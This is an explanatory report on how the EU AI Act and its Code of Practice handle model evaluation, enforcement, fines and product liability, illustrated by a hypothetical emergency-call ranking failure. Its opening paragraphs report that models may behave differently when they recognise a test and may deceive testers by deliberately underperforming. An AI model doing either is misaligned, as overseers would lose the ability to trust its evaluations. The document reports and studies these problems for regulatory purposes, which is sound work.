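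There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, although recognition alone does not prove that it does. In 2025, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. A test can also overstate risk, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do something in it that it would not do to a real person.

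However many tests a model passes, the results put an upper limit on its failure rate only in situations like those tested, and the model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Code requires providers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming, and to use the best available techniques, but those techniques may not be good enough.

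Ordinary benchmarks have more basic faults. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and many aimed to measure things with no agreed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Most did not test for systemic risk, and large developers' own evaluations may be more careful. But the simple benchmarks that can exempt a model from outside testing come largely from this literature.

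### Do developers mark their own exam?

Under the Code, the provider chooses the tests, the risk tiers and the safety margin, and usually the outside evaluators. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable. Critics say this lets developers design and grade their own assessments.

The best argument for requiring providers to use the best current method, rather than a fixed list of tests, is that tests go out of date quickly, so the requirement is more likely to stay relevant than the list. If a standards committee had made Cybench the official measure of cyber offence in 2024, with a firm pass mark, the standard would have been nearly useless by early 2026, probably long before the committee could have replaced it. Samwald and colleagues want to credit providers that find better methods.

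The AI Office and outside researchers also have some means of checking the provider's judgement. Signatories must give the Office a full report on the model by the time they release it, or within 15 business days afterwards if the Office agrees that they are acting in good faith and they supply an interim version. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the conditions under which the provider's reasoning would no longer hold. The samples allow an official to notice when a model failed a task because of a software bug. Outside researchers who test the model after release may publish their findings, and the provider can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

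The Code separates some of the roles inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who oversee it, monitor it and provide assurance. The simplest way to comply is to assign monitoring to a senior manager who is not also in charge of research or products. This separation is useful, but the manager still works for a company that earns money from a model only if it releases it.

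On balance, the defence is a much better argument for flexible methods than for flexible limits. Google's researchers are well placed to work out how to measure persuasion but, like the makers of HIV tests, have no special authority to set the limit. The AI Office could leave the methods open and still require providers to fix their tiers and margins before testing, and to publish them. Providers currently have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

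Outside evaluators are a weaker check if the provider chooses them and controls their access. The AI Office could instead assign evaluators from a pool, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned the factories' auditors. This would help most with cyber offence, where a second team can repeat the measurement. For loss of control, an evaluator who reports that the risk can't be determined would at least not depend on the provider for the next contract.

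### The Commission as examiner

The Commission can also test a model itself. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, its AI Office may do so to check compliance when the documents and information it has requested from the provider are insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and independent experts may be appointed to do the work.

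The European Commission restates in a 2026 implementing regulation on these evaluations that it can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. An examiner using an ordinary interface sees only what a customer sees. The examiner may need to look at a model's internal workings, as Anthropic's researchers did, to find out whether it behaves differently when it detects a likely test.

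Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this is not an approval procedure because the Act does not require a provider to wait for an evaluation.

These powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman asked about OpenAI's agents said that the Commission could evaluate models and, in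 extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission did not appear to have published its own evaluation of any model.

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 5 to 15 providers are subject to the systemic-risk duties, that is about two to seven people per provider. This might be enough to read the reports and question weak reasoning, but not to repeat the tests for every new model. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post.

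The Commission is buying some of the missing expertise through a tender for technical help with AI safety, opened in 2025 and worth about €9 million. Four of its six lots match the risks named in the Code, one covers wider social risks, and one is for software to run evaluations of agents. The contractors' work includes modelling the risks and building evaluations. The average of €1.5 million per lot is modest compared with what developers spend, but it could pay for tests that providers have not seen and therefore cannot train their models to pass.

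Official tests would also let the AI Office compare providers on one scale, which it cannot do while each provider chooses its own tests. Official status would not make the tests valid, however, and it would give providers a strong incentive to score well on them. For manipulation, the contractors would first need to show that test scores correlate with real effects on people in several EU countries and languages.

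## What happens when an authority or an injured person challenges the claim?

Suppose a man in Malta has a stroke, and his wife dials 112 and describes it in Maltese. The software that ranks waiting calls puts hers near the back of the queue. The ambulance comes forty minutes late, and the man survives with a permanent disability. The provider launched the software in 2028 and declared, based on tests in English, that it conforms to the AI Act. A market surveillance authority can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system, and the man can sue for compensation.

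No authority can have ruled on such a case under the Act yet, because the obligations for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

### How a case reaches the authority

Serious harm to a person's health is a "serious incident" under the Act. In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider must do so as soon as it establishes that a link with the system is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Even a routine software update could destroy the evidence. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

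A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights is also a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by a recruitment program qualifies. But a provider whose bias test found nothing will probably not think there is an incident to report. Such cases are more likely to start with a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, and a rejected applicant can first ask the employer to explain what part the program played in the decision. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle each complainant to an investigation.

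An equality body has a stronger position. It can obtain the provider's documentation through the authority. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, the body can make a reasoned request for a test of the system, and the authority must then organise one.

### What the authority may demand

Market surveillance authorities get their general powers from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which the AI Act extends to AI systems. They can inspect premises, obtain samples of a product and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act also gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need these for their task.

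Access to source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can base on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Even then, the code may not be enough to assess a neural network, because it describes how the computation runs, while the behaviour depends mostly on parameters learned in training. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to the trained model and its parameters, but Article 74 does not mention parameters. An authority that wants them would have to rely on its general power to examine samples.

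If the provider built its system on another company's model and the authority can't get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Within 30 days, the Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant.

### Who has to prove what?

Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, not just the one that seems to have failed. How it proceeds depends on whether the provider followed a cited standard.

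| | Provider followed a cited standard | Provider used its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The authority presumes conformity with the requirements the standard covers | No presumption |
| What the authority can show | The provider misapplied the standard, the standard does not cover the risk, or the system fails the requirement anyway | The method is unsound, or the system fails the requirement |
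| If the evidence is inconclusive | The presumption stands | The provider has not demonstrated conformity |

The last row matters most where no validated test exists. Article 16 obliges a provider to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so inconclusive evidence counts against a provider that relied on its own method. Bitkom therefore stresses the value of a comprehensive risk assessment, which a manufacturer may need in an inspection or after an accident. The authority still can't ban a system merely by saying it is unconvinced; it must state its grounds, normally hear the provider first, and choose a proportionate measure. A court might well accept inconclusive evidence as a reason to order more tests but not a recall.

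If the authority finds a breach, it sets a deadline for the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The deadline is at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter period. That is far too short to collect several hundred urgent Maltese calls and retest the system, so in practice the provider would have to stop the system from ranking Maltese calls and pass them to a person.

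If the provider does not act, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must also take appropriate action. If one objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. The authority must also indicate whether the fault lies in a cited standard. If the Commission agrees that it does, it starts the procedure for objecting to the standard, which can end the presumption of conformity for everyone who follows it.

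Many products covered by Annex I have similar procedures of their own, which apply instead.

### An empty file and a bad system

Article 83 lists formal breaches, including a missing CE mark, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing registration, and unavailable technical documentation. The authority does not have to show that the system is dangerous. It first tells the provider to fix the breach. If the breach persists, the authority must restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

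Documentation that exists but justifies nothing is harder to classify. Suppose the provider's entire explanation of its accuracy test is that it "followed industry best practice". Article 83 does not clearly apply, because the documentation is available. But keeping documentation that demonstrates compliance is itself a requirement for high-risk systems, so an empty justification is legally a substantive breach, even if the system works perfectly.

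This lets authorities act against an unsupported claim without measuring anything. But an authority with few engineers could spend its time on inadequate documentation, which is easy to prove, and leave alone a provider whose documentation is thorough but whose system is unfair. Correcting the documentation doesn't settle whether the system meets the requirement, so a careful authority would treat a poor justification as a reason to examine the system itself.

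### A system that complies and is still dangerous

If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, Article 82 requires the authority to make the provider or another responsible firm remove the risk. The authority then informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified.

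Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This overlaps with Article 9, which already requires any remaining risk to be acceptable, so a system with an unacceptable risk would seem not to comply. The power is most useful against a provider that followed a cited standard in full, because the authority can act on evidence that people are being hurt without first proving that the standard is inadequate. It also helps where nobody can say what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, since the authority can rely on the harm instead. The authority must still establish that there is a risk, which remains difficult for a suspected bias that no test reliably detects.

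### Proving a failure without a validated test

The authority may have no better test than the provider. It can draw on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How the provider can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in real use | The system does worse than the provider stated | The cases are few or untypical |
| The authority's own tests | The provider's result does not hold on new data | Nobody has validated the authority's test either |
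| Contradictions in the file | The provider's evidence does not support its claim | The wording is wrong but the system is sound |
| Departure from common practice | Others use a safer method or design | The field has no settled practice |

A few real failures can refute a precise claim. Suppose the provider claims in its file that, in every language, the system ranks fewer than 1% of urgent calls too low. The authority takes a random sample of 100 urgent Maltese calls from the emergency centre's records, and dispatchers find that the system ranked five of them too low. If the true rate were 1%, only about one such sample in 290 would contain five or more failures. The authority therefore has good evidence against this provider's figure, although it has not validated a general test of accuracy. The calculation would mean little if the authority had taken the 100 calls from complaints.

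For recruitment programs, where wrongful rejections are hard to see, the authority would do better to repeat the provider's own test with new CVs. A provider would find it harder to dismiss the method on which it based its declaration than an unfamiliar one. Authorities that lack the expertise can call on experts from the Act's scientific panel, and the Commission must designate testing support structures to advise them.

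Contradictions in the provider's documents are often the quickest route to a challenge, since the authority only has to read them. A brochure that promises "all EU languages" and a test report that covers three are enough to open a case. Common practice is the weakest of the four routes in a new field, but it becomes persuasive once most competitors transfer calls in untested languages to a person.

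Authorities won an older case by argument under machinery law. Denmark banned an Italian earth-moving machine, the Multione S630, because the maker sold it without a structure to protect the driver from falling objects. The maker replied that not every use of the machine carried that risk. In 2013 the Commission found the ban justified, and in *CSF v Commission* (2015) the EU's General Court dismissed the maker's challenge. The dispute depended on which uses the maker had to foresee. An authority could argue in the same way against a system that ranks Maltese calls in Malta but has never been tested on them. But it could not use such an argument to settle whether a given difference between male and female applicants is small enough.

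### Which date counts?

A standard cited in 2029 does not retroactively make a system sold in 2028 unlawful, but copies sold later must meet the state of the art at that time. How this applies to hosted software is less clear, because a new customer gets access to the same running program rather than a separate copy.

A new standard can still affect systems already in use. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on performance throughout a system's life and evaluate its "continuous compliance". If a standard introduces the first sound test for some property and an older system fails it badly, the provider has reason to think that the system never met the requirement, and must correct the system. The provider could reply that the system met the requirement as people understood it in 2028. That answer is reasonable if the new standard raises the expected level of performance, but poor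 if the new test reveals a fault the system always had.

The provider uses incident reports and monitoring data to update the file in the same way. After the stroke case, it can no longer cite its English tests as evidence for Maltese calls. It has to revise the risk analysis and either test the system in Maltese or stop it from ranking those calls.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Adding Maltese to the intended purpose plainly qualifies. Monthly retraining does not if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. For an unplanned update, the provider has to judge whether compliance is affected, which is difficult if it never had a sound way to measure compliance. It should at least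 rerun its original tests after each update so that it can show what changed.

If a system is exempt because it was on sale before the obligations began, it becomes subject to conformity assessment once the provider significantly changes its design.

### Fines

The Act sets maximum fines, and member states write the detailed rules. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching a provider's obligations, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or notified body in reply to a request. In each case, the higher figure applies to large firms and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Since the 2026 amendments, the lower figure also applies to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

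| | Breach of provider's obligations | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm, turnover €20 million | up to €600,000 | up to €200,000 |
| Large firm, turnover €2 billion | up to €60 million | up to €20 million |

Authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, how far the provider cooperated, and whether it reported the problem itself. These factors favour a provider that documents the limits of its tests. A provider that hands over a file claiming accuracy in 24 languages, knowing it tested only three, risks the fine for misleading information as well as the fine for the underlying breach.

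For systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a provider comply with an order. (The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under a separate article.)

### Suing for compensation

None of this compensates the man who had the stroke, but he can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added products launched on that day, which the original wording left out.

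The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. According to recital 24 of the Council of the EU's text, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. If a recruitment program unfairly rejects a woman, she therefore has to rely on discrimination law or other national rules.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 European Parliament debate in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its fines do not go to the people harmed.

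Under the 2024 directive, a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to prevent that harm counts towards a finding of defect. A court could treat an emergency ranking system the same way, but one wrong ranking may not be enough, because even a good system makes some mistakes.

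Several rules help the claimant. Once he has made a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which would include the technical documentation and test results. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the provider to compile the material and present it in an understandable form. It presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the provider fails to disclose the evidence;
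- the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut all these presumptions.

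Standards are voluntary, unlike the requirements of the AI Act, so departing from a standard creates no presumption of defect. Following a standard is useful evidence of care in design, but it does not give the provider a defence in court. A recall counts as evidence but does not create a presumption of defect either.

The two laws also start to apply at different times. If the provider had launched the system in spring 2027, the man could have sued under the directive but not relied on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which would not yet have been mandatory. The same would be true of later copies of an exempt system.

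### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

A provider escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. At first sight, this defence suits a provider that had no validated test. The article *development risks defence in the digital age* describes the defence as one of the most problematic parts of adapting liability law to digital products.

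The standard for this defence is much stricter than the AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art". Recital 52 of the directive refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the provider had it. A month-old paper that reveals a fault in emotion recognition may be too new to change what the AI Act requires but still be enough to defeat the defence. The knowledge must be accessible, however, and in a 1997 case about the old directive, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to know.

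Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers a known risk that no test can detect. In 1999 a court in Amsterdam accepted the defence for donated blood that carried HIV, because the infection was too recent for any test to detect. In 2001 the High Court in London rejected it for blood that carried hepatitis C, including blood supplied before a screening test was available. It reasoned that suppliers knew some blood was infected, even though they could not tell which. The new directive does not clearly settle the point. If courts follow the London ruling, the lack of a validated test will rarely protect an AI provider, because developers know in general terms that their systems can fail in untested languages or for untested groups.

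The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. A software provider that could still update its system in 2031 may therefore be liable for a defect that no one could have discovered at launch. Member states may also keep existing rules that exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules under the old directive.

### A file that admits "not tested in Maltese"

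The man's lawyer will probably obtain the technical file. How an admission in the file affects the provider depends largely on how the system treated Maltese calls.

| File and system | Before the authority | In court |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the gap and passes Maltese calls to a person | Shows that the provider found the risk and controlled it | Supports the argument that the design was safe |
| Admits the gap but ranks Maltese calls anyway | Honest, but shows a known risk left in place | Helps to establish a defect and defeats the defence based on scientific knowledge |
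| Does not mention Maltese and ranks the calls anyway | Shows a gap in the risk analysis | The lack of any Maltese test comes out on disclosure |

In the middle case, the admission makes a fine for misleading information unlikely and may reduce a fine for the breach itself if the provider also cooperated. It also helps the provider that the admission warned the emergency centre, which may have ignored the instructions.

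The same sentence hurts the provider more in court, because it proves that the provider foresaw the problem. The man can argue that the provider breached its duty under Article 9 to reduce risks through design, since the system could have recognised Maltese and passed the call on. Such a breach would lead the court to presume a defect. The provider can't plausibly say that nobody could have discovered the fault, because Maltese-speaking dispatchers could have found it by checking a few hundred calls. It also can't rely on the warning alone, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the caller never saw this one.

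Leaving the sentence out, as a lawyer might therefore advise, would gain the provider little, because liability does not depend on what the provider knew and the test records would show that none of the calls was in Maltese. It would also deprive the emergency centre of a warning that might have prevented the injury, and expose the provider to a fine if it later gave an authority an incomplete account.

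Routing does not remove all liability. If the system mistook the woman's Maltese for Italian and ranked the call, the provider would need to show how often that happens and why the design was still as safe as the public could expect. A test of language recognition on several hundred Maltese calls would help, though a court could still find the system defective. The provider would owe the man no less if the emergency centre also contributed to the delay, for example by employing too few call-takers. National law determines whether the provider can recover part of the money from the centre.
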